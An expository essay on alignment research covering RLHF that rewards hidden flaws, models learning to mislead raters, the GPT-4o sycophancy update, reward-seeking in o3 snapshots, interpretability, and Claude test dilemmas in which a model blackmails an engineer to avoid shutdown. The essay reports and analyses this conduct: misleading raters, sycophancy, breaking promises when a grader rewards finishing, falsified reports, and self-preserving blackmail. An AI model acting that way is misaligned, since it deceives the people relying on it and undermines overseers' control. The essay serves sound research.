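Suppose two responses are identical except that one contains a flaw. Raters who notice the flaw choose the other response, and raters who don't notice it choose at random. If raters notice the flaw with probability d, they choose the better response with probability d + (1 − d)/2. This is 95% for a flaw that raters notice 90% of the time, such as a rude opening, and 55% for one that they notice 10% of the time, such as an invented quotation.

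Solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the difference in reward gives ln(p/(1 − p)):

visible flaw: ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94  
hidden flaw: ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20

The model therefore gets almost 15 times as much reward for removing the visible flaw, even if the hidden one does more harm. More ratings would make both numbers more precise but would not narrow the gap between them.

The effect of training on hidden flaws depends on whether removing visible flaws interferes with removing hidden ones. Suppose the visible flaw and the hidden flaw each occur in half of the model's responses, independently of each other, and τ = 1. Training then reduces the visible flaw to 5% of responses and the hidden flaw to 45%, even though raters almost never see the hidden one.

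Now suppose the raters and the reward are the same as before, but the model can avoid one flaw only by adding another. On a difficult question, it can either give no evidence, which raters notice 90% of the time, or invent a quotation, which they notice 10% of the time. If the reward model adds up the penalties for separate flaws, inventing a quotation earns 2.94 − 0.20 = 2.74 more than giving no evidence. A model that invented quotations in 10% of such answers before training would do so in 63% afterward.

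Filtering the ratings can further reduce the penalty for the hidden flaw. If five people rate a pair, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them notices the flaw, but in 80% of those cases only one does. A rule that keeps the three closest ratings will tend to discard that person's rating.

### Do models learn to mislead their raters?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Both tasks have known solutions, so the researchers could check whether the work people approved was correct.

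The researchers trained models with about 7 billion weights. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot responses. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. A pilot study had found that people checked a program with 2.4 simple tests on average, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem.

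People then judged responses from before and after this training without knowing which was which. The 35 raters for the reading task had three minutes per question and could look at the passage. The ten programming students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
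|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training. Approval rose in all three settings, but correctness hardly improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the general chat reward. In the first setting, the raters ended up doing worse than chance. They used the full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code, so the raters were not putting in less effort. The trained reading models cited invented statistics and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote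 code that was hard to follow but often passed every test the programmers thought of.

Later work has weakened these results considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that it cut the passages to fewer than 500 tokens before giving them to the model. By GPT-4o's assessment, this made 86–88% of the questions impossible to answer. The reward models didn't receive the passage at all, so they couldn't check an argument against it. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, about 98% of the model's answers were the same letter.

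They then repeated the experiment with the general chat reward, giving both models the full passage. They also switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward rose with it. When they kept the other changes but brought back the cut passages and the missing context, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not rerun the other two settings or the study with human raters.

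*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team, Wen and colleagues. They say that many companies truncate long inputs to save computation, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to read it. The second point is partly convincing, because most people would need far longer than three minutes to read 5,000 tokens. But the human raters could at least search the passage for a quotation, which the reward model could not do. Truncating the passage for the language model is harder to defend, because it left the model with little to learn except how to sound right.

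The study therefore shows that a model trained against a judge who lacks the evidence can fool people, but not how often ordinary RLHF does this. The programming result may hold up better. The code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. Both versions of the reading experiment also fit the example of the two flaws, since training improved the answer when the judge could see whether it was correct and otherwise improved the argument.

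Other experiments also support the original claim. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest case from a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that Sunday and began restoring the previous version the next day.

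OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its review. OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals, and this update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI published no measurements of how much each change contributed, so the role of the thumbs data is plausible but unproven.

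OpenAI's account of the testing is more certain, because the company was describing its own decisions. Its offline evaluations, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. So did A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new model while OpenAI tracked their ratings, preferences and usage. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not specifically flag sycophancy. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, even though its published guidelines discouraged the behavior and staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company released the update because users liked it, and later called the release the wrong decision.

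The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because it relied partly on the same kind of signal. If users give a thumbs-up to responses that agree with them, a model trained on those ratings should do well when other users rate it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had already called it "perilous" to evaluate a model using the same people whose judgments trained it. Good results show only that the model has learned to satisfy those people, whose judgments may miss what matters.

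Thumbs ratings also come too early to reflect some kinds of harm. A user can say at once whether a reply was pleasant, but may need weeks to find out whether quitting a job was a mistake. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on its community forum, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It later said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let qualitative concerns block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

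### The case for leaving hard comparisons out

Researchers have a sound statistical reason to drop comparisons that people find hard. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days. They chose the same response again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better", but only 58.6% of the time, not far above chance, when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers therefore tested models only on the stronger preferences.

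A filter can also make the remaining labels more accurate. In the hidden-flaw example, each rater chooses the better response 55% of the time. If three people rate every pair and the developer keeps only unanimous verdicts, 65% of the remaining labels are right. But this removes 74% of the hidden-flaw pairs, compared with 14% of the visible-flaw pairs. It also improves accuracy only if raters choose the better response more than half the time. If an invented quotation impresses them so much that they choose it only 45% of the time, unanimous verdicts are right only 35% of the time.

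Experiments on training also support the filter. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They ranked comparisons by how hard they were for similar models to learn and left out the hardest, which raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, by 9–16%. Wrong labels were apparently not the main problem with the hardest comparisons, since reversing the labels of the hardest 40% did not help. The optimal share of data to keep rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion weights to 81% for one with 14 billion, so a cutoff that suits a small model may discard comparisons that a larger one could use.

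Discarding pairs with nearly equal ratings may also waste information that another training method could use. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, confirmed that these pairs do harm under DPO, which can make both responses less likely. But training the model simply to imitate the better response in these pairs improved its performance. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) goes further and selects pairs whose two responses get similar rewards from an already trained model.

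Statistical theory gives some reason to prefer close comparisons. In the Bradley–Terry model, if the responses differ equally in other respects, the information in a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a rater prefers the first response. This is 0.25 when raters are evenly split and about 0.05 when 95% of them agree, so the even split is roughly five times as informative. But the formula assumes that raters are split because the responses are similarly good. If they are split because nobody noticed that one response contains an invented quotation, asking more raters mostly gives a more precise estimate of a preference that doesn't take the error into account.

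The benchmarks in these training experiments have a similar limitation. Language models judge the responses on AlpacaEval 2, and they also supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback, the main dataset that both Gao and Pang used. A higher win rate shows that leaving out hard comparisons improves the qualities such a judge can detect, but it doesn't show how leaving them out affects flaws the judge would miss.

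Developers can also make hard comparisons easier to judge. For mathematics and code, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found language models more efficient and reliable than its human annotators, who were not experts in every kind of problem. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) asks developers to publish each annotator's label instead of an average, so that others can study why people disagreed. More effort can settle some disagreements. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Few projects can discuss every pair, so it matters whether training on easy cases is enough for hard ones.

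## Training on cases people can check and hoping the rest follows

Developers may lose nothing by training only on cases that people can check, because the behavior they train may carry over to the rest. Researchers call this *easy-to-hard generalization*. A pretrained language model has learned from a huge amount of text how to solve many problems, perhaps including some that are too hard for the people who label its training data. Further training may therefore only need to get the model to use what it has learned, rather than teach it the answers to hard questions. Easy questions with reliable labels might do that as well as hard ones, or even better, since people make more mistakes when they label hard questions.

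### Easy questions as training for hard ones

Two studies from 2024 gave encouraging results. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, gave a model either easy questions with answers, hard questions with answers, or no examples, and then tested it on hard questions only. They measured how much of the benefit of hard examples the easy ones provided:

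supervision gap recovered = (E − N) / (H − N)

N is the model's accuracy on hard questions with no examples, H is its accuracy after hard examples, and E is its accuracy after easy examples. If N is 50%, H is 60% and E is 58%, the easy examples recovered 80% of the gap between N and H.

Hase and colleagues mainly used Llama-2-70b, an open model with 70 billion weights. Their four datasets covered school science, high-school and college science and mathematics, general-knowledge trivia, and math word problems. They used seven measures of difficulty, including school grade, expert rating and number of reasoning steps. In one comparison, the model saw ten high-school questions with their answers, then answered college questions. Easy examples in the prompt recovered 70–100% of the gap. Fine-tuning on 160 examples gave similar results, except on the math word problems, where easy data did worse.

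Ten questions can hardly teach a model college physics. Hase and colleagues conclude that the examples draw out knowledge the model already has, largely regardless of how hard they are. They also found that easy examples can work better when the labels on hard ones are unreliable. On the high-school and college questions, easy data worked better once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong.

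The benefit shrank as the training examples became easier relative to the test questions. On college questions, training on eighth-grade science examples recovered 74% of the gap, and training on third-grade examples recovered 57%. Because the measure is relative, a model can recover 100% of the gap and still get most hard questions wrong if training on hard examples doesn't help it much either.

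### Graders trained on easy mathematics

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) started from the idea that judging a solution is easier than producing one, so a grader trained on easy problems might still be useful on hard ones. They trained graders on solutions to problems from levels 1 to 3 of MATH, a collection of competition problems with five levels of difficulty. The graders learned to judge individual steps, and some also judged the final answer. They then used the graders to score solutions at all five levels.

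A grader can help choose among many attempts. A model with 34 billion parameters wrote 1,024 solutions to each problem in a 500-problem test that covered all difficulty levels. Choosing each final answer by a vote weighted by the solutions' grades solved 52.5% of the problems. A model of the same size, also trained on easy problems, solved at most 46.0% when the most common of 256 answers was chosen without a grader. Graders improved on such majority votes more for hard problems than for easy ones. In programming, using a grader trained only on introductory tasks to pick the best of 16 programs solved 10.7% of interview-level tasks, compared with 3.3% for a single program.

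Sun and colleagues also used the graders as the reward in reinforcement learning. Their best model with 7 billion weights solved 34.0% of the test problems, slightly more than the 33.0% of the previous best system, which had trained on all levels. This is weaker evidence of progress on hard problems than it seems, because most of the gain from reinforcement learning was on easier ones. The model had solved 28.8% before reinforcement learning, so it gained 26 problems. The accuracies for each level imply that 23 of these were at levels 1 to 3 and only three at levels 4 and 5. With other training data, the gain was 41 easy problems and seven hard ones. Sun and colleagues also chose which version of each trained model to keep by its accuracy on 500 further problems from all five levels, which a developer who couldn't check hard answers would be unable to do.

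The main experiments in both studies use correct labels for easy tasks, unlike weak-to-strong supervision, which trains a strong model on a weaker model's unreliable labels.

### Weaker transfer in later tests

The models in both studies were far weaker than current ones, and later results are less consistent. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) estimated each question's difficulty from how thousands of language models had done on it, using the Bradley–Terry formula with a model's ability and a question's difficulty in place of the two rewards. They sorted the questions in each of six benchmarks into ten equal groups by difficulty, fine-tuned seven models with 1 to 14 billion weights on one group at a time, and tested them on the other nine. Training helped less as the difference in difficulty between the training and test groups grew,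 and sometimes the trained model did worse than the original.

These results conflict with those of Hase and colleagues less than they appear to. Kordi and colleagues compare each trained model with the original, which is E − N in the formula above. A small difference can mean that easy data failed, or that hard data wouldn't have helped either. On the school science questions, for instance, training on any group barely changed performance on the others.

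"Hard" also means different things in the two studies. Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, mostly had little to do with which questions models got wrong. Those measures are the relevant ones for a developer who depends on human labels. But if questions that are hard for people are often not much harder for the model, transfer from easy to hard questions is less impressive, and it would not be evidence of transfer to questions that are hard for both people and models.

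The training method also matters. Kordi and colleagues trained models only to imitate correct answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that every method except plain imitation improved results on harder versions of a task, such as five-step plans after training on three-step plans. Reinforcement learning worked best. But when the test used a different representation of the same procedure, transfer was almost zero or negative. A two-stage training program improved it considerably. Unchecked cases can differ from checked ones in more than difficulty, and these other differences may be harder for models to generalize across.

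### The hard questions all had answer keys

Hase and colleagues needed reliable answers to their hard questions to grade the models, so they used questions that people can already check, given enough expertise and time. They warn that the results may not extend to questions for which almost no amount of human effort produces reliable labels, such as unsolved scientific problems. They also could not rule out that the models had seen some of the test questions during pretraining.

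The later studies share the first limitation, and a larger benchmark would not remove it. In all of them, "hard" means expensive to label. Safety researchers worry most about cases where people would confidently give the wrong label, and an experiment scored with human labels would mark the right answer in those cases as a mistake.

### Two reporters in a vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes how training on checkable cases could fail even if every label is correct. Its example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The machinery is too complicated for people to operate, so an AI system runs it. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the camera would show if the system carried out a given plan. The system searches for plans whose predicted footage people would rate highly.

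A plan can look good on camera even though it lets a thief take the diamond and leave a perfect fake in its place. To predict the footage correctly, the predictor has to represent the swap somewhere in its calculations, because the swap is why a diamond still appears. To use this information, the developers add a second output to the network, the *reporter*, which answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can't train it on swaps that nobody can detect, because people would label these incorrectly. So they train it on scenarios in which a weaker AI runs the vault and people can tell what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly when people can't tell.

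Christiano and colleagues compare two reporters that this training might produce. The *direct translator* turns the predictor's information about the world into an answer. The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the plan and the footage, and gives that answer. Asked whether the diamond is still there, they would respond as follows:

| What happens | What a person would conclude | Direct translator | Human simulator |
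|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | It is there | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it out in view of the camera | It is gone | No | No |
| A thief hangs a crooked photo of it over the lens | It is gone | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | It is there | No | Yes |

The developers can label the first three cases correctly. The two reporters agree on those cases, so they have the same training loss and the labels don't favor either one. Labeling mistakes would favor the human simulator. If people mislabel 100 of 10,000 training cases in predictable ways, the human simulator can match all 10,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only the 9,900 correct ones.

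An obvious response is to label harder cases. The developers could ask someone to operate the vault, try to fool the people watching and then label the result. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person might think of, and the operator exploits one. An observer who considers only a few of the others will miss it, so a reporter that simulates this observer will give the wrong answer. But a reporter that simulates a tireless observer, who checks all 100, will answer correctly. It will still answer incorrectly if the AI uses a weakness that no person would think of. The developers could also give the operator AI assistants, but the reporter could then simulate a person with the same assistants. Each improvement lets people check more cases, but doesn't determine how the reporter will behave in the cases they still can't check.

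This argument shows only that training could produce the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues look for worst cases and reject any method for which they can describe a plausible failure. They also find it plausible at first sight that training would produce the direct translator instead, because the predictor already has the information and translating it may be the most natural way to answer.

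The results on easy-to-hard generalization only partly settle whether the model learned to report what is true or to predict what a person would say. If it had learned to imitate someone who knows only high-school science, it should have done badly on college questions, and it didn't. But a model that predicts what an expert would say would score as well as one that reports what is true, because experts wrote the answer key.

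Researchers therefore need some other reason to expect training to produce the direct translator. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) uses learning theory to study how many requirements a learner must observe before it does well on a larger family of them. Its guarantees depend on assumptions about how the observed requirements relate to the unobserved ones. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest for solutions to the vault problem, include a strategy that uses pairs of worlds with identical footage, where the diamond is safe in one world and stolen in the other. The human simulator has to give the same answers in both, so the strategy rewards reporters whose answers depend on what is actually happening.

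### When another feature stands out more than truth

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a simple kind of reporter called a *linear probe*, which computes a score from a model's internal activations. In this study, the score indicates whether a statement is true. They trained one probe on easy statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to much harder material. They also tested methods that use no labels.

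In one test, the methods had to pick the correct solution to a math problem from two options, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points, while extra punctuation usually changed it by less than 5. In another test, the prompt asked the model whether political statements were factually correct. The outputs of the easy-to-hard probe and nearly every other method matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy.

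These errors resemble the human simulator's, since the methods partly tracked someone's opinion instead of the truth. They don't show that a model trained more thoroughly would do the same. Canavan and colleagues did not test methods that fine-tune the whole model, and most of these experiments used a model with only 8 billion weights.

The easy-to-hard probe also had one clear success, at telling safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. It's surprising that comparing numbers prepares a probe for this at all. With a 70-billion-weight model, the probe ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one 87% of the time, compared with 67% with the smaller model and 50% for guessing.

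None of the methods reliably recognized questions without a definite answer. When Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to math problems with statements of political values, the methods were about as confident about the values as about the math. The researchers could find these failures because they had labels. They warn that in real use, where nobody has labels for the hard cases, a method could fail unnoticed until it caused serious harm.

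### Models that follow their grader

Reinforcement learning creates a similar ambiguity. A model may do what its developers intend, or it may do whatever it expects the grader to reward. Both tendencies produce the same behavior as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency *reward-seeking*. The study, by OpenAI and the evaluation organization Apollo Research, measured it by changing what models believe about their graders.

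Models can behave differently when they recognize a test, so the researchers did not simply state the grader's preferences in the prompt. They fine-tuned each model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents that described these preferences as facts. In one set of documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy of the model read documents that reversed the preferences. The *grader gap* is

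rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them and users don't − rate when users want them and the grader doesn't.

The documents need to give the grader and users opposing preferences. If they described only the grader's preference for comprehensions, a model with the goal of helping users might write comprehensions too, because the grader's preference would be evidence of what users like. Its behavior would then look like reward-seeking.

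To validate the measure, Højmark and colleagues trained models to please a particular party. The model trained to please the grader favored it over users by 81 points on short programming tasks. The model trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader in three of the four evaluations. The original model already favored the grader, and the training may have been too weak to overcome that.

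The main experiment used four snapshots of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, taken during a reinforcement learning run aimed only at capabilities, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader gap grew during training, while conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little. The evidence for this growth was clear in some evaluations and mixed in others.

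Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty instead of coding style. In this test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool, and the task then turns out to require that tool. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewards honesty |
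|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two conditions grew from 16 to 78 points, and a second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern. If the developers had tested only the late snapshot that expected a reward for honesty, they would have seen a model that almost always kept its word. In an example from a companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asked a late snapshot for a random odd number. Stray data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

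Training that rewards cheating strengthened the tendency. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the open model gpt-oss-120b had an average grader gap of 33 points. The gap was 86 points for a version that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on tests. The same kind of training raised the gap for another model, Kimi K2.5, only from 2 to 15 points.

The study shows that ordinary training on checkable tasks can make a model's honesty depend more on what it expects the grader to reward. More training cases of the same kind may not solve this, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants gets full reward on those too. The study doesn't show how often deployed models act on what they imagine a grader wants, because the snapshots are not the o3 that OpenAI released and the researchers had planted false beliefs about the grader in them.

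### Training on actions and training on reasons

Developers can choose what to teach in the cases they can check. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one where a model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The paper attributes the misbehavior to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations, while in the dilemmas the model works as an agent that uses tools.

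Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the test, in which the AI resists a similar temptation. This reduced misbehavior on the test only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses with instructions that encouraged ethical reasoning, and removed the instructions before training. The AI still resisted the temptation in every example, but its responses were more likely to discuss the values at stake. Training on these responses reduced misbehavior to about 3%, and to about 1% with almost three times as much data. The gap between the two kinds of training was similar when they used equal numbers of examples, so the amount of data does not explain it.

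Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it improves the score that developers watch without making the model much safer in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

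A dataset that looked much less like the test generalized better. In each example, a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma and the AI gives a thoughtful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. About 3 million tokens of this "difficult advice" matched the effect of about 85 million tokens of test-like examples, and the resulting model did better on the broader audit. Answer quality was crucial. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, misbehavior on the test was 19%.

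Other training material unlike the test also helped. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding descriptions of unneeded tools to conversations about harmful requests also made the model improve faster on the dilemmas.

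Kutasov and colleagues found that training on one kind of case can improve a model's behavior on quite different ones, and that how closely the training resembles the test is a poor guide to whether it will help. They don't fully understand why their methods work, and they don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

They could distinguish the narrow improvement from the broad one only because they had kept audits that the training was not modeled on. This fits the argument in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that a training proxy is no better than the evaluations behind it. The audits cover only some failures, and a model that behaves well because it expects a grader to reward it could also pass them.

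## Interpretability on models and behaviors that can be taken apart

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* study the computation behind a model's behavior to find out why the model behaves as it does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the field's aim as understanding the mechanisms behind a network's capabilities well enough to serve practical goals.

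A large network has too many parts for researchers to explain them all, so they have to choose what to study. They have often picked small models and behaviors with clean inputs and one right answer, and they publish the explanations that score well on their tests. These choices make the work feasible, but they can also make the published explanations unrepresentative of what models do.

### What a circuit explanation claims

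Most language models are transformers, which carry a list of numbers for each token of text through a series of layers. In each layer, *attention heads* copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and neurons then process each token separately. A *circuit* is a small set of these parts that performs a particular task, and a circuit explanation describes what each part contributes.

For example, quoted text in the programming language Python must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. Researchers might propose that one neuron records which mark came first and that an attention head copies this record to the end of the text. They can test this with *activation patching*. They run the model on text with a double mark and save the neuron's activation. They then run it on the same text with a single mark, replacing the neuron's activation with the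 saved one. If the model now closes with a double mark, the neuron carries the information.

*Ablation* disables part of a model, for instance by setting its activation to zero or fixing it at its average value. If a circuit is necessary for a task, ablating it should ruin the model's performance on that task. If the circuit is sufficient, ablating everything else should do little harm. A *faithfulness score* usually measures sufficiency, for example by dividing the circuit's performance on its own by the full model's.

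These tests can mislead. If two heads can each supply the answer, removing either one alone changes nothing, and a researcher who tests one part at a time will conclude that neither matters. Freezing a neuron at its average value can also leave information in the model. If 90% of the training text uses single marks, the average will favor single marks, and the model may get those cases right without reading the opening mark. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* that seemingly minor choices about how to ablate can change the scores considerably. A high score also applies only to the prompts tested, and the same neuron may do something different in other text.

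### From modular addition to multiple choice

One of the most complete explanations is of a network that does only one task. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For 100 and 50, the answer is 37. Training used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and the network eventually learned to answer the others too.

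The researchers found that it treats numbers as angles. For inputs a and b, its score for a possible answer c is roughly a sum of terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

with a few different whole numbers k. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. With only one value of k, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, almost as much. Different values of k have different near misses, so adding several terms makes the right answer stand out. When the researchers removed the frequencies in this formula, performance collapsed, while removing the others did no harm.

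The task made this level of detail possible because the researchers could run every input and recognize the trigonometry once they saw it. But the network performed only this task, so the study could not show how to find one algorithm among the many that a language model uses.

In *Interpretability in the wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) moved to a real language model, studying how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some attention heads detect that John appears twice, others direct attention away from John, and others copy the remaining name, Mary. The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads. Some of these are backups that take over when the researchers disable the main copying heads, so the problem of redundant parts does occur in practice.

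The circuit alone reached 87% of the full model's performance, measured by the average difference between the scores of the two names, which was 3.10 for the circuit and 3.56 for the model. These differences correspond to odds of about 22 to 1 and 35 to 1 in favor of the right name, so the circuit looks less complete when measured by odds. The explanation covers attention heads but not neurons, and the prompts all follow a few templates with two names, so the explanation does not show how GPT-2 handles names in general.

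The behavior studied in a large model can still be an easy one. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at DeepMind, 2023) examines how Chinchilla chooses the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question once it knows which answer is right. Chinchilla has 70 billion weights, more than 500 times as many as GPT-2 small. Existing techniques worked at this scale and identified a small group of heads and neuron layers that determine the letter. Some of the heads seemed to represent an answer's position in the list, such as second or third, but this only partly explained their behavior when the labels were random letters instead of A to D. The study did not cover how Chinchilla knew the right answer, which is the more important question for anyone who wants to know whether a model is reporting its beliefs.

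### Success rates on production models

Anthropic's *attribution graphs* have been applied to models that people use. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) first builds a *replacement model*, in which the layers of neurons are replaced by a more readable component trained to imitate them. This component uses a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The graph then shows how the features active on one prompt influence each other and the answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas contributed to the answer Austin. After the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered Sacramento.

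Anthropic's companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), reports that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. The case studies come from these successes, and the team warned that even they capture only a small part of the mechanism. The prompts were not a random sample of what users ask, so the rate could be quite different for ordinary requests.

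The graphs sometimes fail because they take attention patterns as given. They can show that information moved from one word to another, but not why the model attended to the source word. Anthropic's researchers later wrote that this omission makes the graphs useless for many prompts. They developed a way to trace how the model chooses which word to attend to, which should help when the computation depends mainly on that choice.

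Other researchers tested whether readable features help with practical tasks. A *sparse autoencoder* learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature matches a concept. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used such features to classify text in 113 datasets, including tests with few examples or wrong labels, where they expected the features to have an advantage. The features did better on some datasets but did not consistently improve on simple classifiers trained directly on the activations. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods detected concepts better than sparse autoencoders did, and that plain instructions in the prompt were the best way to make a model talk about a given concept.

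Labeled examples may explain much of the difference. Researchers who have labeled examples of what they are looking for can train a classifier to detect it. Features are more useful when researchers don't know what to look for. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports a similar division for single neurons. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in modified models, which is closer to what safety researchers need when they can't list the possible problems in advance.

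### Models trained to be readable

Researchers can also change the model instead of the method. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models in which almost all weights are zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). As in certified training, the developer restricts the network so that later analysis is more likely to succeed. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily take part in dozens of unrelated computations, and a researcher can follow each connection individually.

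The models learned to predict Python code. After each training step, the algorithm kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. It kept nearly all the weights at first and gradually kept fewer, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained.

To measure readability, the team wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform well with the rest of the model frozen at its average values. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, *dense* models that predicted code equally well. Removing these circuits from the sparse models severely damaged performance, so they were necessary as well as sufficient.

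The circuit for closing quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and the second to copy its type. The four components that do this have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so most of their connections aren't used for this task. Gao and colleagues found that only some parts of the circuit mean the same thing across all the training text.

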